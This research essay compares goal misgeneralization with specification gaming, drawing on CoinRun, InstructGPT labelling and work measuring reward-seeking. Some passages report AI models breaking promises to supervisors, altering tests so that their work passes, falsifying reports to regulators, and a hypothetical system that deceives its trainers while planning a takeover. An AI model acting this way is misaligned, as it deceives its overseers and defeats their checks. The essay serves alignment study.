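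Tree Gridworld, also from *Goal Misgeneralization*, has no separate test, and the agent never stops learning. It earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. As it got better at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. The same reward function can favor fast or sustainable chopping, depending only on how far ahead the agent looks, so there may be no reward to correct. The agent recovered because it had experienced scarcity. When the researchers set the regrowth rate to zero for an empty grid, the agent drove the trees extinct and couldn't recover.

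Extra variety also affects what the retraining test can detect. If CoinRun's designers had used the wall reward, randomly placed coins in 2% of the levels would create states where the two rewards disagree. The chance that 1,000 levels include no randomly placed coin is $0.98^{1000}$, or about two in a billion, so the bound for rare disagreements would no longer limit how much the two agents can differ. Retraining with the coin reward would then probably fix the failure, and the tester would correctly attribute the failure to the wall reward.

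Until someone made that correction, though, the new levels would do harm, because more varied levels help only if the reward in them is correct. The agent would earn 10 for running past a coin in the middle of the level, which it had never had the chance to do before.

### Training on levels with high regret

Designers who don't know which unintended goal to expect can't easily choose the extra levels by hand. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes letting an adversary choose them. The adversary looks for levels in which the agent has high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own:

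$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a level and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the average discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns in it under the reward $R$. A mouse that ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. The adversary therefore keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it. An adversary that instead picked levels with low returns could choose ones where no policy can earn much, and the paper shows that training against it can still lead to goal misgeneralization.

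The paper calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the unintended goal falls more than a set amount $C$ short of the best return for the true goal. Because this definition concerns behaviour rather than reward values, an ordinary Keys and Chests maze could contain many steps at which the two rewards differ and still not be distinguishing, if every policy that is best under one reward is also best under the other.

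Two theorems compare ordinary training with minimax regret training, which minimizes the agent's regret in the worst levels an adversary can choose. Both allow training to fall short of the best possible result by up to a margin $\varepsilon$. In the theorem about ordinary training, returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, ordinary training can produce a policy that is optimal for the unintended goal in deployment but falls more than $\beta C$ short of optimal on the true goal. This can happen because a policy that behaves well in ordinary levels and badly in distinguishing ones loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are 1%, $\beta$ is 90% and $C$ is 0.5, a policy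 that scores within 1% of perfect in training could lose more than 0.45 in deployment.

With minimax regret, a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible loses at most $\varepsilon$ in deployment. The theorem assumes that the policy can see which level it is in, so one policy could be perfect in all of them, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore also on average over any mixture of levels. The paper gives a slightly weaker version for agents that can't see everything.

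The theorem about ordinary training shows only that a bad policy is possible. It leaves out inductive biases, so it can't predict how often training will produce one. The paper therefore also reports experiments on agents trained in computer-generated grids. Training on a fixed random mixture of levels led to goal misgeneralization. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, and the more advanced ones failed less often, but they did not always find the policies that the theory guarantees.

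The guarantee also depends on the reward being correct in levels where the intended and flawed goals differ. If the written reward is for reaching the corner, a mouse that always goes there has no regret in any level, so the adversary gains nothing by moving the cheese. Minimax regret training would then guarantee that the mouse pursues the corner almost perfectly. With a corrected reward, the adversary could find levels where this mouse has high regret, provided it could build levels with the cheese elsewhere. If every level available before deployment has the cheese in the corner, the method can't help. For such cases, the paper points to work that makes other assumptions, such as research on agents that recognize unfamiliar situations and ask an expert.

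Some unintended goals may survive however varied the training is. For example, an agent could pursue the reward itself, doing whatever it expects its grader to score highly. If the grader is always right, this goal agrees with the intended one in every training situation. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes such reward-seeking more likely.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking by taking models with different amounts of reinforcement learning, teaching them what their grader and another authority each like, and tracking which one the models tried to please. vigji (2026) tried to replicate their result with the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* but did not find the effect.

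### What selects a goal when the reward does not

When several goals fit the rewards, Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one, that suit the network's inductive biases, or that give more frequent feedback. For example, an agent must collect keys before it can open chests, and it can learn to go right without learning to recognize a coin.

Brown and Young (2026) studied this choice on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to find an object in computer-generated mazes. The object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in red, blue or black, which makes 12 possible goals. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step.

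Twelve agents trained on a single goal. The researchers then trained copies of each agent further, each copy on one of eight red or black goals, which gave 96 more agents. Another 190 agents trained with distractors, objects whose presence had no effect on the reward, bringing the total to 298. The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects, and covered all 276 pairs of them. For each pair, every agent ran through 100 mazes, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first.

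An agent trained only on red crosses without distractors would have received the same rewards in training whether the reward was for crosses, red things or any object at all. Yet the agents showed clear preferences between objects in the tests. For each of the 108 agents trained without distractors, Brown and Young scored the objects using a method like chess ratings. In about 90% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

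Shape generally mattered more than colour. Agents preferred crosses most and black least. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more in their maze, where the agent followed yellow and ignored the line. Both teams used PPO and mazes, but Langosco and colleagues compared only one pair of objects. Some colours and shapes are clearly easier to learn than others, so neither result shows that agents generally prefer shape or colour.

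Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more, and they valued the second goal's new feature much less than they would have without the shared one.

Brown and Young explain this with a small model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Each stage of training raises the values of the current goal's features until the goal reaches a target value, $1/\tau$. Without distractors, the update is approximately

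$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

where $\phi$ lists the goal's features, $w$ holds the numbers that training changes, and $S$ makes some features easier to learn than others. The feature values are $Sw$. To see how it works, let $w$ start at 0, let the target be 5, and let $S$ simply multiply colours by 1 and crosses by 2. Training on red crosses then gives $S^{\top}\phi$ entries of 1 for red and 2 for cross, with a squared length of 5. The fraction is $5/5 = 1$, so $w$ becomes 1 for red and 2 for cross, and the feature values are 1 and 4.

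| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Red crosses, then black crosses | 1 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Black crosses only | 0 | 1 | 4 |

After the first stage, a blue cross is worth 4 and a red ring 1. In this model, the agent reaches the cross about 20 ($e^3$) times as often as the ring. When training moves on to black crosses, they are already worth 4, so the agent has little left to learn. Black gains only 0.2, compared with 1 for an agent that trains on black crosses from the start. Red keeps its value because the second stage doesn't involve red objects. Reversing the order of the stages would swap the values of red and black.

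The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. With 57 fitted parameters shared by all 298 agents, it predicted their choices better than the alternatives the researchers tried. A version fitted only to single-stage agents also predicted the choices of two-stage agents. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences. Brown and Young used one type of network, one algorithm and one random seed per agent, so the results may not carry over to other systems.

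These findings mean that when a system has gone through several stages of training, a tester has to restart retraining from the beginning of the earliest stage whose reward might have been wrong. Suppose the designers mistakenly rewarded red crosses in the first stage and correctly rewarded black crosses in the second, and the agent goes after red objects in deployment. If the tester restarts from the end of the first stage, the second-stage reward is already correct, so retraining reproduces the same agent and the tester wrongly concludes that the rewards were fine.

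## Systems trained on human judgments

In the games above, the reward is a program that anyone can run on a new level. A chatbot's reward usually comes from people who compared some of its answers, so answers that nobody compared have no values. To find the written reward for such an answer, a tester has to ask those people or guess.

### What one label records

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early family of language models that follow users' instructions. About 40 contractors, called labellers, ranked answers to users' prompts, usually four to nine per prompt. InstructGPT's written reward has the two layers described earlier: the labels and the scores of a reward model trained on them.

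Pairs of labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If labellers judge independently and all comparisons are equally contentious, each labeller sides with the majority view about 84% of the time, because $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$. About one label in six would then go against what most of the team would have chosen. To save money, OpenAI collected only one person's judgment on most comparisons, so the data don't show which labels these are.

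When labellers disagree, it is unclear what it means for the written and intended rewards to agree in training. If the designers want what most labellers want, the two rewards disagree on a sixth of the individual labels. They may still agree on every comparison if we take the written reward to be the team's typical judgment.

Noisy labels also make the retraining test harder to control. Developers can reuse a random seed, but not reproduce human judgments exactly. If they asked other members of the same team to label everything again under the same instructions, about 27% of the labels would change. To isolate the effect of a correction, testers should therefore reuse the old labels and change only those it concerns.

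Disagreement also affects the strength of the reward. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, fitted so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 84% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, A's score should be about 1.7 higher. If they split evenly, the scores should be equal, so the reward favours neither answer.

### InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting

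When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave detailed advice, although OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. *Goal Misgeneralization* lists this as a "possible example" of the phenomenon and offers two explanations. Training may have consisted mostly of innocent questions, for which informative answers are also harmless. InstructGPT could then have learned to give informative answers to everything, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right. Alternatively, the feedback may have been wrong, with labellers preferring harmful advice to a refusal because OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first.

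OpenAI knew that its training instructions to labellers differed from its aims. In the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They had not done this in training because it required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. Such clear evidence of a gap between the written and intended rewards is unusual. But the gap could affect training only if labellers saw harmful questions and followed the training instructions.

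One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of informative answers to harmful questions were probably quite noisy, with some labellers preferring such answers and others not. *Goal Misgeneralization* therefore leaves open whether InstructGPT's behaviour on these questions is an example of goal misgeneralization. If the guess is right and labellers split about evenly, the reward model would have scored informative answers and refusals about equally. InstructGPT's answers would then have depended mostly on behaviour learned elsewhere in training, even though about half of the labels were wrong.

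Ouyang and colleagues suggest different causes for two milder failures. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to tell. The researchers suspect that it hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. They suspect that it accepted the false premise because few training prompts contained one. Correcting the existing labels might reduce the hedging, but it would probably do little to stop InstructGPT from accepting false premises, because few of those labels were relevant.

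### How labellers would have rated a refusal

The paper that introduced the shoplifting example proposes classifying it by asking how labellers would have reacted if the model had politely declined to answer. If they would have preferred the refusal, the failure is goal misgeneralization. Otherwise it is specification gaming.

This check requires no training. It concerns what the existing feedback process would have rewarded, whereas the retraining test concerns what would happen if the designers corrected the feedback. The two can give different results, as the table shows for a tester who corrects only wrong labels and reuses the seed.

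| Harmful questions in training | Labellers would have preferred | Result of the check | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refusal | Goal misgeneralization | Same model, same failure |
| None | Advice | Specification gaming | Same model, same failure |
| Many, with refusals among the answers | Refusal | Goal misgeneralization | Same model, same failure |
| Many, with refusals among the answers | Advice | Specification gaming | Different model, which may refuse |

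The methods conflict in the second row. The instructions were bad, but labellers never had to apply them to a harmful question, so correcting the instructions changes nothing. This case is the human-feedback analogue of the wall reward in CoinRun.

Training can also include harmful questions without including refusals. If every answer to a harmful question is harmful, labellers can only choose among harmful answers, and correcting their choices may not teach the model to refuse. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI added artificial examples of refusals to GPT-4's training, partly so that the model would try refusing during reinforcement learning. It also told contractors to reward refusals of certain requests, and added a reward from a classifier. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, comparing GPT-4 with InstructGPT can't show which change mattered.

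The result of the check depends on which instructions the labellers follow. Under InstructGPT's training instructions they might prefer the advice, but under its evaluation instructions they should prefer the refusal. If 55% prefer the refusal, somebody also has to decide whether that majority is large enough. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* reports that the model sometimes misbehaved on prompts where the labelling instructions were underspecified. For those prompts, the check may have no definite answer until somebody completes the instructions.

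A refusal may not be the intended answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that choosing between full compliance and outright refusal works badly for some subjects. For example, a general answer to a biology question may be safe even when a detailed one could help someone do harm. For such questions, a tester would also need to ask labellers about partial answers.

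### Two stories about pull requests

In 2023, Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, described two scenarios in which an AI system writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. In both, human programmers check each request and merge the useful ones into the code, and the system receives a reward for each merge. The programmers never make a mistake in training.

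In the first scenario, the deployed system builds farms where people must spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. The second scenario adds that the system had noticed it was in training, and wrote useful pull requests to trick people into trusting it while it planned to take over and build the farms.

Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers to classify the scenarios. A majority called the first an outer failure, meaning a flaw in the reward, and almost all called the second an inner failure, meaning a flaw in the learned goal. These answers are inconsistent, because the second scenario is the same as the first but with more information. Anyone who is sure that the second is an inner failure should call the first either inner or ambiguous.

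The researchers might have assumed that the first scenario involved no deception, since Shah didn't mention any. Shah doubts this explanation, because people often describe an AI system's behaviour without describing its reasoning. The participants also changed their minds quickly when discussing the question. The quiz was small and informal, but it suggests that even specialists don't apply the two terms consistently.

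The first scenario is hard to classify because the reward could be described as being for pull requests that a programmer judges useful or for pull requests that a programmer merges. The two descriptions give the same values throughout training, but a forced merge on the farm earns nothing under the first and full reward under the second. If the reward were a program, its code would show which description was right. When people provide the reward, someone has to decide what "the same feedback" would mean on the farm.

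### Good outputs and good reasons

Shah considers several classifications, one of which depends only on whether the feedback in training was good. Using it lets us avoid the question about the farm, but we then need a definition of good feedback.

If good feedback is feedback that rewards good outputs and not bad ones, then the feedback was good in both scenarios and both failures are inner, because the programmers merged only useful pull requests. If good feedback must reward only good outputs that the system chose for good reasons, then the feedback in the second scenario was bad and the failure is outer, because the programmers rewarded useful code that the system wrote to deceive them. Under this second definition, the first scenario is ambiguous because its description doesn't include the system's reasons.

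The choice of definition also determines whether retraining can change anything. If the intended reward depends only on outputs, it matches the written reward throughout training, and retraining with the same seed reproduces the system. If it depends on reasons, we have to write it as

$$r_t = R'(m_t, s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $m_t$ is again the training program's memory, which includes the network's weights. The earlier proof still applies for as long as the rewards agree. But in the second scenario they stop agreeing the first time the system earns a reward for a deceptive pull request. The same training history can therefore contain no disagreements or thousands of them, depending on whether the designers care about reasons.

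To use such a reward, designers would need a way to identify a system's reasons. *Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that interpretability, the study of a network's internal computation, might let developers select models that produce good outputs for good reasons. It warns that this selection might instead produce models that also deceive the interpretability tools.

### Why correct feedback cannot guarantee honesty

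In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on feedback that depends only on behaviour. They ask how developers could train an AI system to honestly report its beliefs, including beliefs about things the developers can't observe.

In their main example, a system reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. The developers see the same reports. Neither the system nor the developers have a measurement of sunshine, so the developers can't reward an answer for matching it. They can only reward the answer that seems most likely to them.

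An honest system gives the answer it considers most likely. Friedl and colleagues contrast this with an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer the evaluator considers most likely. Suppose the wind gauge jams after training and shows no wind. The system learns about the fault, but the developers don't. An honest system estimates the wind from the other measurements, while an evaluation simulator answers that there is no wind. If nothing like this happened in training, both systems would have received the same rewards.

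The proof uses a definition of goals that training can't separate. Let $\sigma$ stand for a set of conditions, such as a climate, that determines how likely different weather reports are, and let $\mathcal{S}$ contain all the conditions available for training. Training is ambiguous between goals $U$ and $\tilde U$ if both have the same optimal policies under every $\sigma$ in $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\sigma^\pi[U] = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\sigma^\pi[\tilde U]$$

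The original and shaped coin rewards meet this condition, although their values differ at every step.

Let $U$ reward true answers and $\tilde U$ reward answers that match the evaluator's judgment. Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but makes mistakes under some other conditions. The proof has three steps.

1. Take a system that always gives the answer the evaluator would accept, under any conditions.
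2. In training, those answers are also the true ones, so the system performs optimally under both goals. A training procedure that accepts any optimal system could produce this one.
3. Under conditions in which the evaluator makes mistakes, the system repeats them even when it knows better.

In step 2, Friedl and colleagues make the crucial assumption that, as far as the developers know, training could produce any system that performs optimally in the training conditions. Real training has inductive biases, which might favour honest systems or evaluation simulators. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't give the probability of a dishonest system. It also assumes that the system and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the system isn't mistaken about what it observes.

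The proof also assumes that any mistake by the evaluator outside training makes the two goals diverge substantially. This seems too strong if mistakes are rare. If the evaluator is wrong about one question in a million, an evaluation simulator is almost as useful as an honest system.

A second theorem covers evaluators who already make mistakes in training. If the system can learn to predict those mistakes, every system that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator. Unpredictable mistakes are less harmful. If an evaluator marks a random 16% of answers wrongly, an honest answer that is true still earns a reward 84% of the time, so answering honestly still earns the most reward on average.

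If InstructGPT's labellers mostly preferred refusals but sometimes chose harmful advice at random, a model would still get more reward on average by refusing. But if they consistently followed the instruction to put helpfulness first, the model would get the most reward by giving harmful advice.

Retraining on the true answers would help if the evaluator had made predictable mistakes, because an evaluation simulator would lose reward whenever it repeated one. It would not help if the evaluator had been right throughout training, because the rewards would not change.

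### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers revealed the CoinRun agent's goal by moving the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the Apollo Research and OpenAI paper mentioned earlier, describes a similar experiment that changes a language model's beliefs. The paper defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

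The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, rather than stating the grader's preference in a prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or realize that it is a test. One copy's documents state that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Neither set shows a model acting on the preferences, so the copies can't simply imitate what they read.

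The researchers then give both copies the same programming tasks and calculate

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a feature such as comprehensions, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents have to include a second party because in early trials, models that learned one party's preference inferred that other parties shared it.

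The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results for four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The experiment covered three coding-style preferences and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Combining the three preferences, each in two directions, with the six pairs of parties gave 36 trained copies of each version. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gaps in the grader's favour grew during the run, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some other tests.

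The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership and the grader had opposite preferences.

| According to the documents, the grader rewards | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
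| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents. The belief that the grader rewards completing the task therefore changed little, while the belief that the grader rewards honesty prevented most of the broken promises. The results were similar in a second test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement correctly identified the favoured party in each case. On the three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

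The growth in reward-seeking appeared in a single training run, and vigji failed to find it in Olmo 3. That failure is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times to get reliable results. A small gap could therefore mean either that a model isn't reward-seeking or that it didn't absorb the documents. Training on the documents may also change a model in other ways, although the researchers' checks give some evidence that these changes don't explain the results.

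A large grader gap doesn't show that the training rewards were wrong. Friedl and colleagues proved that a model could learn to satisfy its evaluator even from perfect feedback, and would have to do so to perform optimally if the feedback contained predictable mistakes. The mistakes are known for one version of gpt-oss-120b, trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The grader used in training accepted programs even when the model had altered the tests meant to check them. This version's average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Finding out whether grading mistakes contributed to o3's gap would require comparing its training rewards with the intended ones.

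## How published definitions classify a reward that is wrong only outside training

Published definitions differ on how to classify a CoinRun agent whose designers rewarded reaching the wall instead of the coin. Every reward this agent received in training was correct. In deployment, it competently runs past the coin and still earns full reward under the written reward function. Some definitions classify this as goal misgeneralization, others as specification gaming, and one as both. The classification depends on which reward function the definition refers to, and on whether that function must be correct everywhere or only on the training states.

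### Four cases

A written reward can be right or wrong in training, and right or wrong in deployment.

| In training | In deployment | Example | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | CoinRun with a reward for the coin | The agent runs past a coin in mid-level |
| Right | Wrong | CoinRun with a reward for the wall | The agent runs past a coin in mid-level |
| Wrong | Right | CoinRun with a faulty reward for a gem that only the training levels contain | The agent stops where the gem used to be |
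| Wrong | Wrong | Block stacking with a reward for the height of the red block's bottom face | The robot turns the red block over |

Langosco and colleagues ran the coin experiment. The block example comes from Google DeepMind. A robot arm was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one, but flipping the red block raised its bottom face with much less effort.

The gem example is invented. Suppose every level has a coin at the right-hand end, and every training level also has a gem on a ledge just before the coin. Touching the gem ends the level, and faulty code gives 10 points for it. The deployment levels have no gems, so the same code correctly rewards only the coin. The agent crosses the level, climbs to the empty ledge and stays there.

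In the coin and wall examples, swapping in the intended reward changes nothing in training, so the failure persists and the tester blames the learned goal. In the other two examples, the swap removes the reward for the bad behaviour. The CoinRun agent would then learn to run on to the coin, and the robot would gain nothing by flipping the block, so the tester blames the reward. In all four examples, the result depends on whether the reward was right in training, not in deployment.

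### Low reward and a visible goal

Langosco and colleagues consider an agent trained to maximize a reward $R$ and then deployed in a different environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns low reward in the new environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears ...", $R'$. They call $R$ the intended objective and $R'$ the behavioural objective.

Their formal version needs a way to tell whether an agent is pursuing anything at all. It compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the system takes through the new environment. Either the path comes from an "agent", which pursues some reward function, or it comes from a "device", a policy that has not been optimized for any reward. There are many possible agents and devices, so each explanation is a weighted average, or mixture:

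$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The weights $\eta_{\text{agt}}$ and $\eta_{\text{dev}}$ are the probabilities of each reward function and each device before anyone has seen the path. The term $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$ is the probability that device $d$ would take the path. For $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$, a popular choice is to make a path's probability proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, so paths that earn more reward under $R$ are more probable. Another option is to train a real system on $R$ and measure how often it takes the path, but this would require far too many resources in practice.

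"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (Definition 2.1) defines a policy as undergoing goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ holds on average for its trajectories in the new environment. Here $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of trajectory $\tau$ under a mixture of goal-directed agents, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability under a mixture of devices, which are policies that don't pursue a goal.

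Suppose, for example, that a system starts in the middle of a corridor of eleven cells and walks straight to the right-hand end, five moves away. If an agent always walks straight to its goal, and each of the other ten cells is equally likely to be the goal, the agent mixture gives this path a probability of 1/10. If a device is equally likely to go left or right in each cell, the device mixture gives the path a probability of $(1/2)^5$, or 1/32. The walk looks goal-directed because it is more probable under the agent mixture. In a corridor of five cells, a walk from the middle to the end takes two moves and has a probability of 1/4 under both mixtures, so it is too short to distinguish an agent from a device.

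In the grid experiment described earlier, the path to the goal's old location was about eight million times more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. For the policy that had memorized one route, the device mixture fitted better by a factor of about 14.

A commenter on *Outer vs inner misalignment* points out that every policy is optimal under some reward function, including a policy that gets stuck in a corner. So the comparison can identify incompetence only if the weights favour reward functions that a person would find reasonable. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful weights over objectives are generally hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

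### One symbol for two rewards

The designers' intentions enter Definition 2.1 only through the condition that test reward is low. They don't affect the two mixtures, because the first sum covers every candidate reward function. But $R$ stands for both the reward used in training and the intended objective, so the definition doesn't specify which should score the test. This doesn't matter in CoinRun, where the two are the same function. In the wall example, the agent's test reward is high under the written reward but low under the intended one.

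If $R$ is read as the intended reward, Definition 2.1 is too broad, because it does not require the training rewards to be correct. The robot that flips blocks is competent, pursues a recognizable goal and earns little of the intended reward. If it does this with new blocks on a new table, it meets both conditions of the definition, although it is a standard example of specification gaming.

Elsewhere, Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but stops correlating with it in the test. They reason that because the policy earns high training reward, whatever it pursues must correlate with the intended objective in training. This inference is valid if the written and intended rewards agree on the training states, as they do for the wall, but it fails for the block, where unwanted behaviour earns high training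 reward.

Their formal definition leaves the wall example open, but their discussion of related work suggests an answer. They write that reward misspecification can produce similar failures when a designer specifies a proxy that gives good performance in training but fails in new environments, and they cite the paper that introduced Lavaland. In a footnote, they add that a misspecified reward gives high scores to the unintended behaviour, whereas models that misgeneralize score "poorly on the training reward". By that standard, which judges behaviour by the written reward, the wall example is misspecification.

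The Lavaland paper uses the same vocabulary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call driving into lava a negative side effect of a misspecified reward, even though a reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour in the lava-free training world. In another version of Lavaland, two sensors always agree about the terrain in training, but the test world contains cells that one sensor identifies as grass and the other as the target. Alice's reward, which was also correct for every cell in training, happens to rely on the sensor that mistakes these cells for the target, so a robot that takes the reward literally heads for them.

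A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reaches the opposite verdict on such cases because it defines $R$ as "the true reward". It otherwise repeats the informal description by Langosco and colleagues almost word for word. An agent undergoes goal misgeneralization if its behaviour maximizes another reward $R'$ in both the training and the test environments, but maximizes $R$ only in training. The agent trained on the wall reward fits this description, with the wall reward as $R'$. The robot that flips blocks does not, because flipping a block never maximized the true reward.

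### Correct feedback or a correct objective

*Goal Misgeneralization* defines the term for any learning system, including ones that don't use reinforcement learning. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when three things are true in the test setting:

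1. The model has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Definition 2.1 has no counterpart to the first condition. If the coin were on a platform too high for the agent to reach, and the agent ran to the wall, Definition 2.1 would still count the failure as goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* would count it as a capability failure if a small amount of tuning could not get the agent onto the platform.

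The paper describes the intended goal as "given by scoring function $s$" and also uses $s$ to select a model in training, so one symbol again has two uses. The function takes a model and a dataset as inputs, and in reinforcement learning the dataset consists of the recorded steps with their rewards. On the training levels, any policy gets the same score from the wall reward as from the coin reward, so the training score can't determine which of the two goals is intended.

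The paper gives two ways to distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. In the first, specification gaming involves incorrect feedback, whereas goal misgeneralization arises because the feedback data was "underspecified", meaning that several goals fit it. By this distinction, the wall example is goal misgeneralization, because every reward in the data is correct and both running to the wall and fetching the coin fit the data.

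The second way uses three objectives, which the paper takes from earlier work by Ortega and others:

- The ideal objective describes the behaviour that the designers wish for.
- The design objective is the one they actually use to build the system.
- The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does.

A mismatch between the ideal and design objectives is specification gaming, and a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives is goal misgeneralization. Under these definitions, the wall example is specification gaming, because the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin (the ideal objective) but wrote a reward for reaching the wall (the design objective). The agent reaches the wall, so its revealed objective matches the design objective.

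The paper presents the two criteria within a few sentences of each other and does not discuss cases where they conflict. The criteria agree whenever the written reward is right everywhere, as it is in most of the paper's examples, and they also agree about the flipped block.

A small change to one of the paper's hypothetical examples makes the definitions disagree. An AI assistant learns to schedule a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when the user likes to meet friends in restaurants. During the pandemic the user wants video calls, but the assistant keeps booking tables and even gives false reassurance about vaccines. *Goal Misgeneralization* classifies this as goal misgeneralization, assuming the reward reflected what the user wanted. If the developers had instead rewarded restaurant bookings, and the user wanted a restaurant every time in training, the assistant would receive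 the same rewards, learn the same policy and give the same false reassurance. The feedback data would be just as correct, but the design objective would no longer match the ideal objective.

### Scoring the behaviour by the original reward

Ngo's first framing in *Outer vs inner misalignment* classifies competent but undesirable behaviour by how highly the original reward function scores it. A high score means reward misspecification, and a low score means goal misgeneralization. Competent, desirable behaviour counts as aligned.

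The agent trained on the wall reward gets 10 points for running past the coin, so under Ngo's first framing, this is a case of reward misspecification. The retraining test gives the opposite result, because retraining with the corrected reward produces the same agent.

The requirement that the behaviour be undesirable affects how another case is classified. Suppose an agent trained on the wall reward happens, by luck, to go to coins in mid-level and stop there. It scores low on the written reward but is clearly pursuing a goal, so Definition 2.1 would count it as misgeneralizing if the written reward scores the test. Ngo counts it as aligned, and explains that without the requirement, a policy could be inner misaligned while being aligned with human values overall.

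*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* gives a higher-stakes example of the conflict, with two hypothetical AI systems that make people happy in training by telling jokes, buying flowers and listening. After deployment, the first system, which cares about "making people happy", locks everyone in separate cells and keeps them full of opiates. The second turns out to have had other goals all along, such as acquiring energy and memory, and it pleased people as a by-product of pursuing them.

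Suppose the written reward for both systems measured how happy people felt. The first system would get a high score for the opiates, and the second would presumably get a low one. Under Ngo's first framing, the first failure would be misspecification and the second would be goal misgeneralization. If the cells never came up in training, correcting the reward to penalize them would leave the training rewards the same, and neither system would change.

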